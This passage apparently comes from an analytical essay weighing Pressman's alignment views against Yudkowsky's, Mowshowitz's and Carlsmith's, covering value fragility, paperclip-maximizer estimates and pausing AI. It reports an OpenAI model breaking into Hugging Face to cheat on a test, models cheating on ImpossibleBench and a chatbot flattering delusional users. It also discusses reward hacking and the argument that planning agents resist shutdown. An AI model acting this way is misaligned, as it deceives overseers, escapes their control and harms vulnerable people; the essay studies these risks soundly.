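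So far, the evidence from 2026 looks more like his worst case. Models are advancing quickly but still cheat. In July, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test of its hacking skills. Pressman called the incident "a warning shot" and wrote that someone should probably make OpenAI slow down and do some real alignment research.

People replying to jdp disagreed about how much the break-in proved. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and one person compared this to Chernobyl, where the operators disabled safety systems to run a safety test. Another was more troubled that the model apparently didn't treat the break-in as wrong and that only the added controls would have stopped it. A third said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheat equally often on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that a model can pass only by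 cheating.

Pressman could answer that these are not yet the generalist agents he had in mind, so his forecast hasn't failed. But the forecast depended on companies being unable to get far without a thorough solution, and they have got far without one, so 80 percent now looks too high.

### The review and the reply from Mowshowitz

Pressman had been much bolder in his September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He wrote that value loading, in the sense of getting an AI to absorb human values and act on them before it is too powerful to correct, "has basically been solved". He complained that people would rather talk about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, than admit it. He also wrote there that alignment as a whole remains unsolved. He thinks so many people have quietly assumed it is solved that the field is in an "alignment winter", and he agrees emphatically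 with the book that the AI companies aren't serious about the problem.

Pressman also disliked the book's parables, remarking that a real emergency does not begin with "Once Upon a Time". Zvi Mowshowitz thought this underrated how hard it is to reach readers who know nothing about AI. He objected mainly to Pressman's claim about value loading, which Pressman had presented as obvious and Mowshowitz thought was false. But Mowshowitz also said he considers alignment less difficult than the book does, largely for reasons related to the ones Pressman was trying to express. He added that even if Pressman is entirely right, things look "pretty grim anyway".

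Pressman was puzzled by the reaction. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's post, he summarised his review as a series of mostly gloomy points about the state of alignment, with some praise for the book and a short complaint about its style. Mowshowitz replied that the claim about value loading came at the start and affected how everything after it read. This is a fair point about the review's presentation, since someone who has just read that a famous problem is solved will not expect Pressman to be alarmed.

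After reading a critique of the review, Pressman conceded that "solved" was "probably an overstatement", which came from his frustration with people who deny that there has been any progress. He meant that developers now have something that could serve as a description of human values, where previously they had nothing. Adopting those values is a different problem. He says he can describe the values of people he strongly disagrees with, and someone could use those descriptions without his ever adopting the values. In the same way, a model's description of human values could guide another model that hasn't adopted them.

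This is very close to Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting preferences and having them, which makes Pressman's impatience with "it understands but it doesn't care" look hasty. He can still claim that a good description of human values may be enough to steer an AI. Someone asked him whether that meant building a general simulator of minds and then telling it to be nice. Jailbreaks show how easily such an instruction can fail. Pressman expects them to become rare once companies have a strong reason to fix them. Companies might, for example, add a planner that detects when a conversation has strayed from its intended course and a mechanism that cuts off unacceptable outputs. He admits that Circuit Breakers, the best-known mechanism of this kind, "was not invincible".

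Pressman still puts progress on alignment closer to 50 percent than to 5, reasoning that a truly impossible problem would have shown no progress. But in the discussion with Mowshowitz he argued that people's values do not extend reliably to new situations, which counts against this optimism. People recoiled from the phonograph and rock music but later came to like them, and American founders who demanded liberty for themselves kept slaves. Pressman was explaining why he wouldn't trust an uploaded human to make a superintelligence's decisions. The same problem applies to a model that has learned our values from our writing, since those values may not yet cover the decisions it will have to make. Pressman thinks human values form a pattern that has more and less reasonable continuations, whatever kind of mind continues it. Even if he is right, someone would still have to get the AI to choose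 a reasonable one.

### Chatbots and delusions

In 2025 newspapers reported that some people had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Yudkowsky said that one such case, in which the chatbot had encouraged a man's psychotic beliefs, proved that language models are not "aligned by default". Pressman doesn't believe in alignment by default either, but he explained the cases differently in an essay that July.

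Pressman thought the alarm about ChatGPT and psychosis was partly a moral panic. ChatGPT had about 122 million users a day, and some of them would have had a first psychotic episode that year anyway. But he also thought the models were far too flattering. OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that praised plainly delusional people for stopping their medication. Pressman blamed training on human ratings, because people like praise and rate it highly. He thought the models know very well that they are talking to someone, and use what they know about people to work out what that person wants to hear. He rejected the comforting idea that a chatbot merely strings likely words together.

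If he is right, the model in these cases understood people without caring about them, and it wasn't secretly scheming. It used its knowledge of a vulnerable person to please him when it should have helped him. Yudkowsky can fairly cite this as evidence that understanding people doesn't produce concern for them. It is also fair for Pressman to answer that the model did what its training rewarded, which was Pope's point about ice cream, and that developers should reward something better.

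Pressman suggested replacing human ratings with constitutional AI or something like it. That would remove human raters' preference for flattery from the training signal, but the AI grader may have weaknesses of its own. When he tried the method, his model first learned to be a little more agreeable.

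## How fragile is value, and how likely is a paperclip maximizer?

Yudkowsky thinks that if an AI's goals match ours only roughly, the future it makes could easily be worth nothing. Pressman thinks such a future could be worth a great deal, and that AIs may well end up with goals roughly like ours because useful minds need many of the things we value.

### Losing one thing

In "Value Is Fragile", Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about feelings, but not about what they refer to, would enjoy feeling that it had made a discovery without discovering anything. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone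 would ruin the future, but not that this is true of every value.

In *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay from the same month, he called sympathy, boredom and consciousness the three most important human qualities, and said that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But he also said that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few qualities. That is a lower standard than his critics tend to assume.

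Yudkowsky disagrees that every intelligent being needs boredom in order to learn. A mind that only repeats itself never learns, but he argues that learning requires only a limited amount of exploration. Someone who moves to a new town and expects to eat out a thousand times should try a fair number of restaurants and then stick with the best. He thinks most possible AIs would treat everything this way, searching for as long as that was useful and then repeating the best thing they had found. People keep wanting novelty for its own sake, which he considers an accident of evolution.

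Each of these examples removes a whole component of human values, which is a rather special kind of small error. Carlsmith gives a more general argument in *An even deeper atheism*. Two ways of scoring futures may agree about all the futures people normally consider, but a superintelligence would search a far larger range, where the two could disagree. If the scores were completely unrelated there, the future that scored highest on the wrong measure would be no better, on the right one, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth about nothing.

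Carlsmith points out that someone still has to show when and why the agreement breaks down. The argument also seems to apply to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of an ideal experience, or with happy lives inside a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would be paperclip maximizers if they got enough power. One can answer that AIs differ from us much more than we differ from each other. That is probably true, but then the size of the difference matters, and the general argument doesn't specify how large a difference is fatal.

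### Can a utility function get bored?

Pressman thinks Yudkowsky's reliance on VNM utility, von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of expressing preferences as numbers, weakens his account of values. On this scale, the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0. If someone is indifferent between a week in Rome and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the week in Rome has a utility of 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency acts as if they were maximising the average of such numbers. People who break the rules can lose money for nothing. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap until they are back with what they started with, but poorer.

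Pressman says the classic theory can't distinguish this folly from missing summer in winter and winter in summer, and therefore can't represent boredom. He is wrong, because the theory leaves open what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are single seasons, no fixed ranking of them can represent boredom. But outcomes can also be whole histories, with a utility of 1 for a summer and a winter in either order and 0 for the same season twice. An agent with these preferences will choose winter after summer and summer after winter, and nobody can exploit it.

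Pressman prefers Leonard Savage's later theory, which treats an act as a function from states of the world to consequences. But Savage's standard axioms assume that a consequence is worth the same in every state, so his theory also has to include boredom in the description of the consequence.

Commenters on "Value Is Fragile" noticed a drawback to the repair. Wei Dai described a program that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and said that no utility function could reproduce it. Others answered that one could, if the outcome included which options were on offer. The reply was that this trick might work for any agent, which would defeat the purpose of the theory. Carlsmith similarly argues that some complicated utility function will fit any pattern of behaviour, but may be useless for predicting what the agent does next.

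This supports Pressman's better objection, that VNM utility is the wrong level for explaining preferences. He compares it to explaining a program's behaviour through assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor runs. Someone who knows that an AI has some utility function still can't tell whether it will want novelty or friends. He also complains that a list of utilities makes boredom and the taste of fat look like the same kind of thing, when boredom is more like part of a mind's learning mechanism.

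None of this makes a paperclip maximizer less dangerous. Pressman himself argues that an agent that plans far ahead should avoid being switched off and keep its goals fixed, since otherwise it wastes the effort it has put into pursuing them. This reasoning applies to any goal, even a stupid one.

### Values learned from a few rewards

Pressman thinks people are born with a small set of rewards, such as warmth and the taste of cold water, and learn most of their other values from these. Even the wish for children may be mostly learned. The sex drive is plainly innate, but he thinks people had large families because children brought labour and protection, and that birth rates have fallen for two centuries because children now cost more than they bring in. By default, he assumes that a human behaviour exists because it is useful for many different goals. If so, AIs that face similar problems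 should come to resemble us in many ways.

Boredom is Pressman's best example. Language models easily get stuck repeating the same word, because each repetition makes another more likely, so a working agent needs something that breaks the loop. He suggests that human boredom is the same mechanism operating over longer periods, or perhaps a drive to explore more when learning slows down.

This is plausible, but an agent can escape loops with much less than human boredom. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, reposted a summary of Yudkowsky's essay with the example that we get tired of playing the same level of a video game, and changing the shade of the pixels doesn't make it a new game. A simple mechanism for avoiding loops might count the new shade as a new game. A paperclip maximizer would need enough curiosity to invent better factories, and perhaps none after that.

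A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* raised the related problem that many human traits may be by-products of the particular way evolution made us do useful things. AIs could learn to do the same things by other means without acquiring those traits.

In an older exchange under "Value Is Fragile", one commenter observed that the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions with a function of 8,000 parts, but that nobody needed to preserve them, because anyone who knew the aim was to win at chess could work out replacements. Another replied that losing those parts would have been a disaster if Deep Blue had loved them for their own sake. Pressman may be right that friendship began as a means to something else, but people now value it for its own sake, and an AI that learned to cooperate might not come to value it that way.

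### The estimate

Yudkowsky has recently described a good future as one with "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". Pressman accepts this description and estimates how likely AI successors are to fit it.

| Property of the successors | Probability | Pressman's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 0.8 | Language models seem self-aware, though nobody knows whether they feel anything |
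| There is more than one of them | 0.9 | Developers expect to run many AIs, and interstellar distances would split up a single one |
| They care about each other | 0.99 | Beings who want to have fun will want to have it together |
| They get bored | 0.9 | Working agents have to escape loops |
| They avoid wireheading | 0.8 | Developers meet reward hacking early and have to solve it |
| They keep actively learning | 0.9 | Successful agents already tend to work through a curriculum of new tasks |
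| They feel they have a will of their own | 0.5 | Companies train models to deny having inner lives |

The first six probabilities multiply to 0.46, which Pressman lowers to one third because his list is incomplete. He leaves out the seventh, for free choice, because he doesn't think a future needs it to be valuable. He argues that physics constrains every choice anyway, and that what matters is that nobody feels coerced. Yudkowsky does include free choice among the things he wants, so anyone who agrees with him should start from the product of all seven, which is 0.23.

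Pressman then multiplies the chances of failure to estimate the probability of a paperclip maximizer, meaning a future that keeps nothing of value:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

He admits that four in ten million seems "a little extreme" and says readers should take his numbers "seriously but not literally". But he thinks they fit his earlier estimate of less than 1 percent.

A commenter asked whether this requires the events to be independent. The first product doesn't require independence if each figure is the chance of one property given that the ones already counted hold. Otherwise, the chance that all six properties hold could be anywhere from 29 to 80 percent. It is at least 29 percent because the six chances of failure add up to 71 percent, and at most 80 percent because that is the chance of the least likely property.

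The second product has a much more serious problem, because the failures are likely to happen together. Pressman expects an AI to be less conscious the more it relies on search. If a company built an AI by attaching an enormous search to a simple goal, that one decision might eliminate consciousness, companionship and boredom. His figures are consistent with anywhere from a 0 to 1 percent chance that all six fail together. The upper limit is the 1 percent chance that the AIs don't care about each other. If he meant that 1 percent to apply only where there are others to care about, the limit rises to 10 percent. The estimate of four in ten million is therefore no evidence that a paperclip maximizer is unlikely.

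It also addresses the wrong question for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's thesis. As commenters pointed out, he thinks one missing essential is enough to ruin the future. On Pressman's figures, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one of the six is missing, or two thirds after his own reduction. Counting any loss as ruin may be a little unfair, since Yudkowsky doesn't think every loss is fatal. If only consciousness, boredom and sympathy are essential, and sympathy means that other AIs exist and care about each other, the chance of keeping all three is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or 64 percent, which leaves a 36 percent chance of ruin. These chances of ruin are conditional on AIs having already replaced us, but they are far above 1 percent.

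Another commenter objected that a paperclip maximizer could have all six properties. It could be a team of conscious AIs that work together, avoid loops, keep learning, and make real paperclips even when they could fake the count. Pressman could answer that a universe full of conscious beings who care about each other is worth something even if they are obsessed with paperclips. That answer is reasonable if they value each other's company for its own sake, but they may give it up when it stops helping if they only find it useful. One reader similarly argued that a superintelligence might discard consciousness if it didn't value it.

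### How human-like must an AI's motives be?

Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the fragility of value. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that his 2025 book doesn't emphasize it much, because present methods are too crude to produce an AI that values everything we do except music and freedom. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training but are best satisfied by something far from what anyone intended.

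Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, grants that an AI would probably ruin the future if it pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could. He thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, since refusing requires less precision than pursuing goals that hard. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise most cats in photographs, though it might fail badly if asked for the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty might still refuse to tell the lies that matter. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen an argument that corrigibility is fragile in the way value is supposed to be.

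He also warns that an AI that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying. He would be alarmed if humanity had to rely on a superintelligence with strange motives.

Pressman can't easily use this defence. He says that plans based on corrigibility come down to keeping a brilliant planner from noticing obvious facts about how to get its reward, so he needs the AI's goals to be good in themselves. He also expects the AI to search hard for ways to achieve those goals, and Carlsmith accepts that small errors are ruinous in that case. For AIs that can't yet overpower everyone, Carlsmith has the stronger reply to Yudkowsky, because his reply needs much less to go right.

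### The two buttons

Pressman uses his estimate to defend his choice between the two buttons. He calculated a score of 0.97 for building AI, with its 10 percent risk of a murderous successor species, and 0.85 for a thirty-year pause, with its 15 percent risk of permanent collapse.

Pressman can treat the collapse as worth almost nothing because so few people would live after it. A population of 580 million lasting a million years would live 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years in total, while Bostrom's lower bound for a civilisation that spreads through the universe is 10³⁴ years of life. Pressman doesn't want to rely too heavily on such numbers, since they would also justify accepting a successor species that kept only a tiny part of what we value.

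His uncertainty about the successors makes little difference to the value of AI. If there is a one-third chance that they are worth 70 percent, and they are otherwise worthless, AI is worth 0.92, compared with 0.90 if they were certain to be paperclip maximizers.

Whether the AI that takes over is a successor species or a paperclip maximizer affects which button to press only when the risk of takeover is between 15 and 50 percent. If p is that risk and v is the value of the future that follows a takeover, building AI is worth 1 − p(1 − v). With a paperclip maximizer, where v is 0, this falls below 0.85 once p passes 15 percent. With Pressman's successor species, it does so once p passes 50 percent. Pressman's 10 percent and Yudkowsky's near-certainty are both outside this range, so the distinction doesn't change the choice at either level of risk.

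The case for a pause is better than the choice between buttons makes it look, because building AI also carries a risk of war, as Pressman's own forecast of wars with autonomous weapons implies. If that risk is 15 percent either way, a pause is better as long as it makes a later takeover any less likely. A thirty-year delay loses almost none of the value of a future as long as the one he imagines. But he assumes that AI will be perfectly safe after the pause. If people waste the time and then face the same 10 percent risk, the pause is worth only about 0.82.

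Pressman also fears that people will have worse values later. He thinks states came to respect ordinary people because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and that automation is ending this need. He doesn't think a ban on superintelligence would help, because countries with ageing populations will build robots anyway. This is a serious reason not to wait, but also a reason to worry about who will control an AI built in a hurry.

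### Heaven or extinction

Pressman thinks the writers around MIRI have trouble seeing such choices because they recognise only two outcomes, heaven and extinction. He traces this to their hope of defeating death. "Value Is Fragile" presents a race between AIs that preserve what makes life interesting and AIs that repeat one boring thing forever. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the essayist Scott Alexander argues that competition will eliminate everything people value unless a friendly superintelligence stops it. Although *Friendship Is Optimal* is a horror story about an AI that gives everyone a perfect life among ponies, it made many readers long for that life.

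According to Pressman, the plan was for a small group to build a self-improving AI in a basement and save the world with it. When progress turned out to depend mainly on computing power, which favours large companies, that hope faded and any ordinary future began to look like doom.

This may explain why some people find the argument for extinction attractive, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. It is also unfair to Yudkowsky's account of value, which allows for strange aliens he would like to befriend. Pressman is more convincing when he says that people who expect only heaven or extinction will neglect everything in between, such as a long decline in which machines make most people unnecessary.

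He quickly dismisses one such outcome himself. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on their investments in an economy run by much smarter minds, but Pressman doubts that those minds would let useless humans keep so much capital. A commenter replied that even the whole Earth would be a trivial share of what such a civilisation owned, so taking it wouldn't be worth the slightest disruption to its society. The risk of disruption might protect people from a society of AIs that depend on each other's good behaviour, but a single paperclip maximizer would have no society to disrupt.
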